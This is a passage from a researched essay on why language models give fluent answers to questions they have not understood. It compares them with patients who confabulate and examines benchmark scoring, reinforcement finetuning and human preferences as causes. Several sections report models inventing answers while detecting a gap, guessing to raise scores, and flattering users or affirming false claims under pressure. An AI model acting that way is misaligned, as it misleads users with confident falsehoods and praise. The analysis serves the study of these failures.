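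These figures also lack a corresponding false-alarm rate. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a design that provides one. It asks eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models each of 194 science questions in two forms, once with the correct answer among the options and once with another wrong answer in its place. Both forms include an option to abstain. A model that abstains too readily fails the first form, and one that always picks an answer fails the second. The same approach would work for BullshitBench if each nonsense question were paired with a sensible one in nearly the same words.

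Across these tests, models most reliably catch questions that are plainly unanswerable, such as those about things nobody knows. The best models also catch most technical nonsense, though the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected only a third of it. Models do worst when a question is ordinary apart from one missing detail, such as a quantity in a school problem or a symptom in a medical case. They may miss the gap because they can easily supply a plausible value themselves and then have everything they need to answer, much as with the unsupported prices in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*. In the prednisone question, for example, a reply with a dose for a 5 kg dog would read as well as one with a dose for a 50 kg dog.

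## Clinical confabulation and how far the comparison holds

A model that gives a dose for a dog of unknown weight resembles some people with brain damage, who answer questions about things they can't remember or see. Their answers are fluent and often plausible, but wrong. Neurologists have studied such patients for more than a century and call this behaviour confabulation. The patients don't mean to deceive anyone and don't realise they are making things up. Many writers now use the word for language models too, but how well it fits depends on what causes confabulation in patients.

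### A patient who thought it was 1976

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old man, C, whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement in the early 2000s. C drank a bottle of whisky a day and had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually in heavy drinkers. He told the staff he was 42 and the year was 1976. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. He also said his brother had emigrated, although his brother visited every week.

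C could still talk and reason. His IQ was 90, not far below his doctors' estimate of 101 before the illness. Many of his false statements had once been true. For example, he said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, but he had held that job three decades earlier. When asked a question he could not have been expected to answer, he said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. Kopelman attributes the persistence of C's confabulation to marked shrinkage of his frontal lobes, which a scan had shown.

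Confabulation can also follow the rupture of an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) on the anterior communicating artery, near the front of the brain. Schnider (2003) describes a 58-year-old woman who, after such a rupture, was convinced that she was at home and had to feed her baby, who was by then over 30. After his aneurysm ruptured, a dentist repeatedly left the hospital because he believed patients were waiting at his clinic.

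### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Neurologists distinguish provoked confabulations, which a question or a memory test prompts, from spontaneous ones, which patients produce unprompted and sometimes act on, as the dentist did. Healthy people also produce the provoked kind if someone presses them for details of a holiday they barely remember. Schnider found that some patients had one kind without the other. Patients who produced more false words in a memory test also tended to recall more real ones, so provoked confabulation may partly result from trying harder to remember.

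Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, tested 29 patients with amnesia for four kinds of confabulation, and also asked them about things that do not exist. Not every patient took every test:

| | Measure | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | More than four false words when recalling a list | 9 of 27 |
| Momentary confabulations | At least one false answer in an interview | 19 of 19 |
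| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | Acting on false beliefs, with confusion about time and place | 10 of 29 |
| Fantastic confabulation | Implausible stories, such as secret missions as a spy | 1 of 29 |
| Answers about non-existent things | At least one invented answer to 15 questions | 5 of 25 |

The last test is the closest to a comprehension failure. It included questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a watercove?" According to the scores Nahum and colleagues give for each patient, the 25 patients invented answers to 15 of 375 such questions, or 4%, so severe amnesia evidently doesn't make people explain every unfamiliar name. GPT-5.5 failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions in MetaMedQA. The comparison is rough, because there is more pressure to answer a multiple-choice exam question than a question about an unknown princess.

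Two findings count against the oldest explanation of confabulation, that patients invent answers to hide embarrassing gaps in their memory. Schnider reports that spontaneous confabulators were no more likely than other amnesic patients to answer questions about non-existent things. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (2015) adds that confabulators say "I don't know" to the same questions as healthy people would. A tendency to fill gaps may still contribute to momentary confabulation, since Nahum and colleagues found that patients who invented more answers about non-existent things also gave more false answers in the interview (a correlation of 0.69).

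### Faulty memories and faulty checks

Morris Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and their colleagues explain confabulation as a failure to check retrieved memories properly. When people try to remember something, a candidate memory comes to mind and they assess whether it fits. In confabulation, they accept a wrong one. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, explain that on this account the check can fail at an early, unconscious stage that gives a memory its feeling of rightness, or during later, deliberate verification.

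In some studies, confabulating patients gave more wrong details about historical events or in retellings of fairy tales and Bible stories. Those errors had nothing to do with the patients' own lives, so a general failure of checking explains them better than confusion between past and present. The pattern is not consistent, though. In interviews by Nahum and colleagues, patients who acted on their confabulations gave more false answers than the others about their own experiences, but not significantly more about general knowledge.

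Armin Schnider's account is narrower. It holds that these patients lack a filter that normally suppresses memories irrelevant to the present. In the main test, people look at a long series of pictures and say which ones have appeared before. About an hour later they see the same pictures in a new order, and must report only the repeats within the second series. By then every picture is familiar, so they need to sense whether a memory belongs to the current series or the earlier one. The test measures the increase in false alarms:

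confusion = (false alarms ÷ correct detections in series 2) − (false alarms ÷ correct detections in series 1)

In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the score averaged 0.52 in patients who acted on their confabulations and 0.18 in the others. In a second test, patients predicted which of two faces would carry a black disk. When the disk failed to appear on the usual face, they should have switched to the other one. Those who acted on their confabulations stayed with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. The dentist made the same kind of error when he kept leaving to meet patients who were never there.

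*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) places the filter in a region at the base of the frontal lobes. Electrical recordings of healthy people during the picture test suggest that the filter acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory becomes active, before the person recognises what the memory is. If so, patients cannot reject an irrelevant memory by reflecting on it, because it already feels current. The evidence for this account is strong for spontaneous confabulation. The tests distinguish patients who have it from other patients well, and their results return to normal as the patients recover. However, the same tests do not predict the false words that patients produce in a memory test.

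William Hirstein, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on confabulation, offers a broader account that also covers patients without amnesia. He proposes that two things must fail. First, a source of knowledge such as memory or vision produces a baseless claim, and then the processes that would normally catch the error let it pass. Langdon, in *Confabulation and delusion*, summarises these as a knowledge error and a checking error. The best evidence comes from patients with damage to the hippocampus but intact frontal lobes, many of whom have the first fault without the second and freely admit that they cannot remember.

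Hirstein's account risks being circular, because any confabulation can be taken as proof that a check failed. The account needs independent evidence that the check failed, which is available for some conditions but thin for others.

The treatment trial by Triviño and colleagues suggests that part of the checking can survive. They gave ten confabulating patients nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, the patients learned 12 items, tried to recall them, and heard whether each answer was right. Afterwards they confabulated less and gave more right answers, and their relatives noticed an improvement in daily life. Ten other patients did not improve while on a waiting list, but the five of them who later received the treatment did. Triviño and colleagues conclude that an early stage of retrieval is impaired while later checking is preserved. The trial was small and not randomized.

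### Patients who do not know that they cannot see

Anton's syndrome comes closest to the behaviour that *MIRAGE* found in models given no images. Hirstein describes patients who are at least partly blind, typically from damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, but insist that they can see and try to answer questions about what is in front of them. In 1965 the neurologist Norman Geschwind wrote of another patient who gave "confabulatory responses" in a visual field test when there was nothing in the field to see. Anton's syndrome is rare and most of the evidence comes from single cases, so there is no reliable figure for how often such blindness leads to denial.

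On the two-part account, these patients have frontal damage as well as blindness. Hirstein (2000) suggests another possibility in an earlier paper, *Self-Deception and Confabulation*, pointing out that a part of the brain can't detect the loss of an input unless it keeps some record of what that input normally supplies. Monitoring input is an extra ability, and the part that puts things into words may lack it.

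This second explanation suits a model that never received the image. A missing image affects the reply only if training has taught the model to treat its absence as important, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-5, so explaining the invented picture doesn't require a second fault.

### Fluent speech without comprehension

Wernicke's aphasia is a loss of language, usually after a stroke that damages the rear of the left temporal lobe. *Intracranial recording in patients with aphasia using nanomaterial-based flexible electronics* recounts the original case, a woman who talked a great deal but could not understand others or find the right words. *From thought to language* (2026) describes the speech of such patients as fluent and grammatical but full of wrong or invented words, and often nearly meaningless. The patients often don't realise that nobody can follow them.

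One likely reason is that people check their speech by listening to it, which requires the comprehension these patients have lost. A model that checks its own answer has a similar problem because it may misread the question again.

The resemblance is poor in other ways. A patient with Wernicke's aphasia has trouble with most speech and gives replies that a listener soon recognises as disordered. A language model understands most inputs, and its reply to one it has misread can be coherent, so its fluency misleads people much more than the patient's does.

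Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, looked for a resemblance in internal activity. They compared resting brain scans of 234 stroke patients with aphasia, 15 stroke patients without it and 63 healthy people to activity in four models (ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and the Japanese LLM-jp-3) that had just processed random inputs.

The method treats changing activity as a ball rolling over a landscape of valleys, and measures how long the ball stays in each valley and how often it moves between each pair. The Gini coefficient of each measure is 0 when the values are equal and close to 1 when a few valleys or routes account for nearly everything. In people with "receptive" aphasia, movement was concentrated on a few routes, and those with more concentrated movement tended to understand less (a correlation of −0.53). The models' two coefficients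 were close to this group's, and significantly higher than those of healthy people and of patients whose main difficulty was speaking.

This is weak evidence that models fail to understand in the way these patients do. Only six patients in the receptive group had Wernicke's aphasia, so the lack of a significant difference between them and the models does not show that the two are alike. The other 46 had conduction aphasia, which mainly affects the ability to repeat words and usually leaves comprehension largely intact. The models also received random inputs, so the experiment did not compare inputs they understood with inputs they didn't. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations in models may have different causes from the symptoms of aphasia.

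### Invented reasons without amnesia

People can also confabulate with an intact memory. Surgeons have sometimes treated epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most of these patients, only the left half can speak. In a test that Hirstein describes, researchers showed a snow scene to the right half of one patient's brain and a chicken claw to the left half. He then chose from a set of pictures, picking a shovel with his left hand and a chicken with his right. When asked why, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The snow scene had not reached the half of his brain that speaks, so he explained the shovel using the claw.

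Hirstein also reports an experiment with two such patients. The experimenter held up an object either where only the right hemisphere could see it or behind the patient's head, where neither could, and asked the patient to name it. The measure was

confabulation index = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + "don't know" answers)

Artificial Analysis calculates its hallucination rate for models in the same way, except that it also counts partial answers in the denominator. The patients were roughly twice as likely to confabulate when the right hemisphere had seen the object, although the speaking hemisphere had not seen it in either case. Hirstein suggests that the right hemisphere passed on a signal that it had the answer, but not the answer itself.

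That explanation is a conjecture based on two patients, but it resembles the way Andrej Karpathy's familiar name led Claude 3.5 Haiku to invent an answer about his papers. In both cases a signal of familiarity may have encouraged an answer without supplying the fact. Unlike Hirstein, Anthropic's researchers could test this by suppressing the signal.

Healthy people also invent reasons for their choices. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, cites a study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among identical pairs of stockings and then gave reasons for preferring one. Johansson, Hall and colleagues studied what psychologists call choice blindness in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly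 handed over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap at once on only about 13% of these trials. Otherwise they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing features that only the rejected face had.

People can therefore confabulate without damage to a checking system. They seem to produce explanations readily and check them only when something seems odd, much as readers assume they have understood a text until they hit a problem. A model's explanation of its own answer should also be treated with caution, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did addition showed.

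### "Hallucination", "confabulation" or "bullshit"

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a model's invented statements. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside cause, and they say language models have no sensory experiences. A confabulation is a mistaken reconstruction shaped by existing knowledge, expectations and context. They consider this much closer to what a model does, and say that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness.

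The first argument is convincing, but the second holds only if one drops part of the usual definition. When clinicians say that someone confabulates, they mean that the person sincerely believes what they say and is unaware that it is baseless, which is a claim about the person's mind. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) therefore compares only outward behaviour, such as filling gaps and keeping a story coherent, and treats the mechanisms as fundamentally different.

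Smith and colleagues compare a language model to a left hemisphere working without the right, and suggest that human oversight could supply what the right hemisphere would have contributed. This analogy is not evidence about how models work.

Some computer scientists use "confabulation" in a narrower sense. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) reserves it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word similarly. This sense is practical because a developer can detect such answers by asking the question several times. But it leaves out consistent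 misreadings, such as answering the altered cowboy riddle with the horse's name every time.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object to the words "hallucination" and "confabulation" because they suggest that something unusual has happened, when a model produces its true sentences by the same process as its false ones. Their paper, *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, takes its preferred term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshitters, who don't care what the truth is, from liars, who try to hide it.

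*When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”*, a summary of an article replying to Hicks and colleagues, contends that calling ChatGPT's output bullshit is a category mistake, because Frankfurt was describing people who have beliefs and choose to ignore the truth, and ChatGPT does neither. Hicks and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing a "soft" kind of bullshit that requires no intention to mislead. It is still disputed whether a system without beliefs can be indifferent to anything.

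The reply adds that the label would suit DeepSeek better than ChatGPT. When its author asked what happened to Gaul if Rome conquered Julius Caesar, ChatGPT tended to question the premise, while DeepSeek tended to go along with it. These trials were informal and have no published counts, but BullshitBench results support the general point that models differ greatly. All of them produce text by predicting tokens, so a label based only on that process cannot explain the difference. Probes also find activity in some models that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, so it is hard to describe the whole network as indifferent.

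### Comparing patients with models

Hirstein gives a definition of confabulation precise enough to test on a model. A person confabulates when they claim something, believe it and are confident of it, but the thought is ill-grounded and they do not know this, though they should. Models clearly make ill-grounded claims, but the other conditions are harder to apply to them.

A confabulation need not be false. A patient who has given the wrong weekday four times and then happens to give the right one may still be confabulating, and so may a model that correctly answers a question about an image it never received. Bernecker holds that a genuine memory must depend in the right way on an earlier representation of what happened. He argues that the decisive feature of confabulation is the lack of this dependence, rather than being ill-grounded.

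Bernecker's criterion is the easiest to apply to models, because researchers can test it without deciding whether a model has beliefs. *Mirage Probes* used a similar test, comparing answers given with and without the image, whether or not the answers were correct.

Belief is harder to establish, but the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran tested for it in patients who denied that their left arm was paralysed. In the experiment, which Hirstein describes, he offered them $10 for tying a shoe, which takes two hands, or $5 for screwing in a light bulb, which takes one. They all chose the shoe and failed, while patients who knew about their paralysis chose the bulb. Barkan and colleagues ran a similar test by offering work to language models. The models' decisions largely followed their overconfident predictions, so the predictions affected what the models did as well as what they said. This doesn't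 establish that the models believed the predictions, because a calculation can guide a decision without anyone believing its result.

| | Patients | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | Old memories, habits or guesses that replace what memory or perception should supply | Patterns from training that fit the rest of the input |
| Check | Impaired by damage, or not used | Signals of a fault exist in some cases but often have little effect on the reply |
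| Awareness | They sincerely believe the claim | Unknown, though some models write down the fault and answer anyway |
| Response to correction | They often keep the belief, but systematic feedback can help | They often change the answer, but the correction does not alter the weights |

The clearest difference is that most of these patients had a working check on their own claims before their injury. When Hirstein says that a patient *should* know a claim is baseless, he means that a properly working brain would have rejected it. A language model has no earlier healthy state, and its training may have encouraged it to invent answers. Any argument that it should have known an answer was baseless needs a different basis, such as what users need or what its internal signals would have allowed it to detect.

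Correction also works differently in patients and models. The patients whom Triviño and colleagues treated were still better at home, but a model's weights stay fixed after a correction. Unless the software stores the correction or the developer retrains the model, the next user may get the same invented answer. A sentence of instruction sometimes changes a model's behaviour immediately, as when researchers told GPT-5.1 that its image had been removed. But the models that Laban and Hayashi tested sometimes kept relying on an early guess after the user had supplied the real figure, which resembles a patient staying with the old face after the disk has moved.

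### When a signal does not change the answer

The clinical accounts fit different failures, and Schnider's fits misreading best. A model that answers the famous cowboy riddle instead of the altered one is using information that was once right but no longer applies, as C did when he gave his job of 30 years earlier. Hirstein's two-part account fits a model that invents an answer and shows no sign of having detected a problem, although the model may have had no check that could fail, as may also be true in Anton's syndrome.

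Neither explains why the reasoning models studied by Gu and colleagues often wrote that information was missing and then answered anyway. The models detected the problem but did not act on it, which is a failure of control rather than of monitoring. Schnider describes a patient who behaved rather like this. He was in Berne but believed that he was in Bordeaux. He conceded that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but still insisted, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

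The split-brain patients are a better comparison for cases where only a probe shows that something is wrong. In both, one part of the system has information that the part producing the words does not use. The patient with the shovel could not say "snow", although his right hemisphere had seen the snow and used that information to guide his left hand. Similarly, the activations in Liu and colleagues' models separated answerable from unanswerable problems much better than the final answers did.

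But the surgeon had cut the connection in the patient's brain, so no request from the researchers could restore it. In the models, the route from the signal to the answer is apparently intact but seldom used, since a simple instruction made Gu and colleagues' models abstain on most of the questions in which they detected a gap. Their usual failure to report a gap must therefore come from how they learned to respond when they detect one.

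## Why models keep answering fluently when they have not understood

If a model detects a gap in its understanding and answers anyway, something in how developers build or test it must favour answering. Researchers have blamed benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", training on problems that always have a solution, people's preference for confident replies, and text prediction itself. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others, and none of them fully explains why a model misreads a question without noticing.

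### Weaknesses that faded and weaknesses that stayed

Many well-known failures of language models have already disappeared. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results by release date and compared the trend's September 2026 value with the effect in the original paper. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

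By this measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. The expired findings lasted about 16 months on average, according to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский's Russian news report on the study.

Invented references are the clearest case of a fluent falsehood that has nearly disappeared. In 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, 55% of the works it cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both models rarely invented a reference, though some other models still invent them. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the rate of invented references in the leading models as at or approaching zero.

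The results on deference to users are mixed. Six of the 11 findings about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) no longer hold, including that models often abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But models have become more likely to adjust their praise to what the user already prefers, and some still give way under pressure. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a test in which a user kept repeating a false claim, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of replies affirmed the claim, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

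Most of the findings that no longer hold were failures of capability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking a fact in the middle of a long text. Those that persisted or grew mostly concern preferences and judgement. Answering an input without understanding it seems to involve both. GPT-5.5 recognised many more unanswerable medical questions than the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that capability helps. But GPT-5.2 answered questions about deleted charts far more often than the older GPT-5, so capability alone is not enough.

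### Generating valid text is harder than recognising it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, a group based mainly at OpenAI, give the most detailed account of why models produce fluent falsehoods. It first appeared in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The revised version opens with the question "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

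The argument begins with pretraining, on the assumption that every statement in the training text is true. Each plausible text that a model might produce belongs either to a set of valid texts, V, which includes "I don't know", or to a set of errors, E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E.

Now imagine a test that asks of each text, "Is this valid?" Half of the examples come from the training text and are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Anyone can use a language model to take this test by looking up the probability it gives to each text. Call the text valid if the probability is above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of examples that this method gets wrong, then

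err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here δ measures calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the texts it labels valid with their total probability in the training distribution.

The inequality holds because either kind of mistake on the test means that the model sometimes generates errors. If the method accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above the cut-off, so the model sometimes produces it. If the method rejects a valid text, the model gives that text too little probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so the missing probability must be on other texts. When δ is small, it can't be on the texts the method accepts. The rejected valid texts can hold at most |V| ÷ |E| of it, so the rest must be on errors. The factor of 2 is there because each kind of example makes up half of the test.

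Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with a person's birthday that its training text never mentions, and "I don't know" is not an option. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The model has no reason to favor any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the method rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often the model will name a wrong date.

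Spelling follows patterns, unlike birthdays, which a model can learn only one at a time. A model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", so the bound is low and pretrained models rarely misspell words.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This follows from Alan Turing's work on sampling, which showed that the share of a sample made up of items that appear once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, roughly 20% of the birthdays that come up later will belong to people the text never covered, so the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, by contrast, because the training text repeats them constantly.

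The 20% figure is a simplification. The full theorem in the 2025 preprint subtracts several terms, the largest of which is usually (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N for N training examples. With a million examples, this term is about 0.12, so the guaranteed error rate falls from 20% to about 8%. With 100 million examples, the term is less than 0.02.

### Are false answers inevitable?

Several writers, including Xu and colleagues in 2024, have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of pretrained models. A developer could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a list of questions with known answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain.

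The inequality implies that a model that never errs on unlearnable facts must have a large δ, so it can't be calibrated in the sense used there. This kind of calibration concerns how often the model produces certain texts, not whether its stated confidence is accurate. A chatbot could therefore say "I don't know" far more often than its training text does and still be right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure.

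The reply is correct, but the imagined system would be nearly useless as a chatbot because it would decline almost every question. The preprint cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some of the valid text. The inequality does not establish how many good answers a model has to give up to avoid bad ones, which is what matters in practice.

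The theory also covers some failures to read the input. The 2025 preprint describes asking models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and telling them to give the number if they knew it. The answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's assistant did no better, with some answers as high as 7. The software splits the word into tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model does not receive the separate letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, got it right by spelling the word out first. Better models can eliminate this error, and Queen and Zou list letter miscounting as an expired finding.

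Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not cover misunderstandings of what a user meant. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles. The theory counts only errors that can be detected from the question and reply alone, so it misses this one. It does count a wrong answer to the altered cowboy riddle, but it does not distinguish answering a different question from other kinds of error.

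### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Post-training is supposed to correct errors left by pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks work against this. In their 2025 preprint, they examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA for science, SWE-bench for software and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade replies from 1 to 10. Judging by its instructions, admitting ignorance could still score lower than a helpful reply with invented details. Benchmarks also typically give no credit for asking for clarification.

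Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and versions of a model, so a version that guesses can be chosen over one that expresses uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

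Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing therefore gives a higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

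c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the guess with a 10% chance is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6, and the model does better to abstain. (The preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the version in *Nature*.) These are the average scores for answering at four thresholds, where abstaining always scores 0:

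| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Lose 1 point (t = 0.5) | Lose 3 points (t = 0.75) | Lose 9 points (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The new proposal, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, is to state the penalty in each question so that a model can decide whether to guess. A model should need more confidence to give a lift's weight limit than to explain an abbreviation, because an invented weight limit does more harm than an invented meaning. When the question stated that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so it had previously held back some answers that it could have got right.

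The *Nature* version adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary scoring, this check reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at all four thresholds. The improvement at the threshold with no penalty for wrong answers is less meaningful than the others, because the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers there instead of abstaining.

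Kalai and colleagues report that, without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by declining every question. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more often when told the penalty was higher, but they were still too confident to abstain often enough.

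### Objections to the scoring explanation

Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argued in a 2025 article, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, that people used to confident answers would leave if a chatbot answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. Estimating uncertainty properly would also need more computing power. A company might reject the solution for these reasons, but they do not show that Kalai and colleagues are wrong about what causes hallucinations. The 30% also looks too high for everyday use. The 20% in Kalai and colleagues' example is a hypothetical share of birthdays, and most people ask chatbots about things that the training text covers many times.

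A more serious weakness is that the evidence about cause is indirect. Kalai and colleagues prove that common scoring methods reward guessing, and their experiment shows that such scores would discourage a developer from adopting one safeguard. But they did not compare the same model trained under two scoring methods. Developers also face the same public benchmarks and still produce very different models. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon declined a much larger share of the questions it couldn't answer than Claude Fable 5.1 did. The benchmarks evidently leave developers considerable freedom to train models that decline.

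A scoring rule also can't help a model that has misread the question if nothing signals the misreading. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer to the altered cowboy riddle because it has in effect answered the famous one. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, its expected score from answering is 0.6 points, so it answers and loses 3. The nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested got 50.7% of the altered riddles right on average. A model with that accuracy that answered every riddle would score 0.507 − 0.493 × 3, or about −0.97 points per riddle.

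Misreading a riddle incurs the penalty, so a model trained with it could in principle learn to avoid the loss. But the riddles it misreads would have to differ from the others in some way that its network can detect. Otherwise training could only lower its confidence on all riddles, including the ones it reads correctly. Penalties should work much better for a missing price or an undefined symbol, where a model often has some sign that something is wrong.

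### Training on problems that always have an answer

Benchmarks affect a model indirectly, through developers' choices, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers uses the same scoring to change the model's weights directly. The model attempts a problem many times, software compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every problem has a solution, training never rewards the response "this problem leaves out a number" but sometimes rewards a lucky guess.

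*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that standard reinforcement finetuning could reduce the rate at which models declined mathematics problems altered to have no answer by more than 80%. This fits the 24% fall in abstention that *AbstentionBench* found in reasoning models.

To fix this, the researchers made about 10% of the training problems unanswerable. This restored much of the models' lost tendency to decline to answer, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. Some of the gain may have come from learning to recognise the alterations, but that would be hard to square with the models' improvement on factual questions. Because the researchers changed the training and observed the result, this is better evidence of a cause than a survey of benchmarks.

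Training on solvable problems may also teach a model to dismiss signs that a problem is faulty. When every training problem has a solution, an apparent gap nearly always means that the model has overlooked something, so the best response is to reread the problem and carry on. This would explain why a model might briefly note a gap and then spend pages trying to get round it, as Gostev saw in GPT-5.4's reasoning, but nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly.

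The effect of training a model on impossible tasks may not last if later training encourages the opposite behavior. That could be why GPT-5's successors were much less cautious than GPT-5 when asked about deleted charts, though the decline may have other causes.

### Confident answers please people

Checkable answers don't exist for most of what people ask a chatbot, and there developers rely more on human preferences. The usual reward model gives each reply a score, r, such that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is

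σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ again turns any number into a probability. Suppose raters see an invented answer beside a request for clarification and choose the invented answer 70% of the time. The reward model will then score the invention higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. Training pushes the language model towards the higher score, even though three raters in ten made the better choice. This can happen whenever raters miss the invention more often than they catch it.

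People seem to miss such errors easily. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Their judgements improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence. People evidently use length as a cue to accuracy, just as readers use ease of reading to judge whether they have followed a text.

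In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, even harmful ones. According to Губайловский, the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate likes and dislikes, which taught the model to please people rather than help them.

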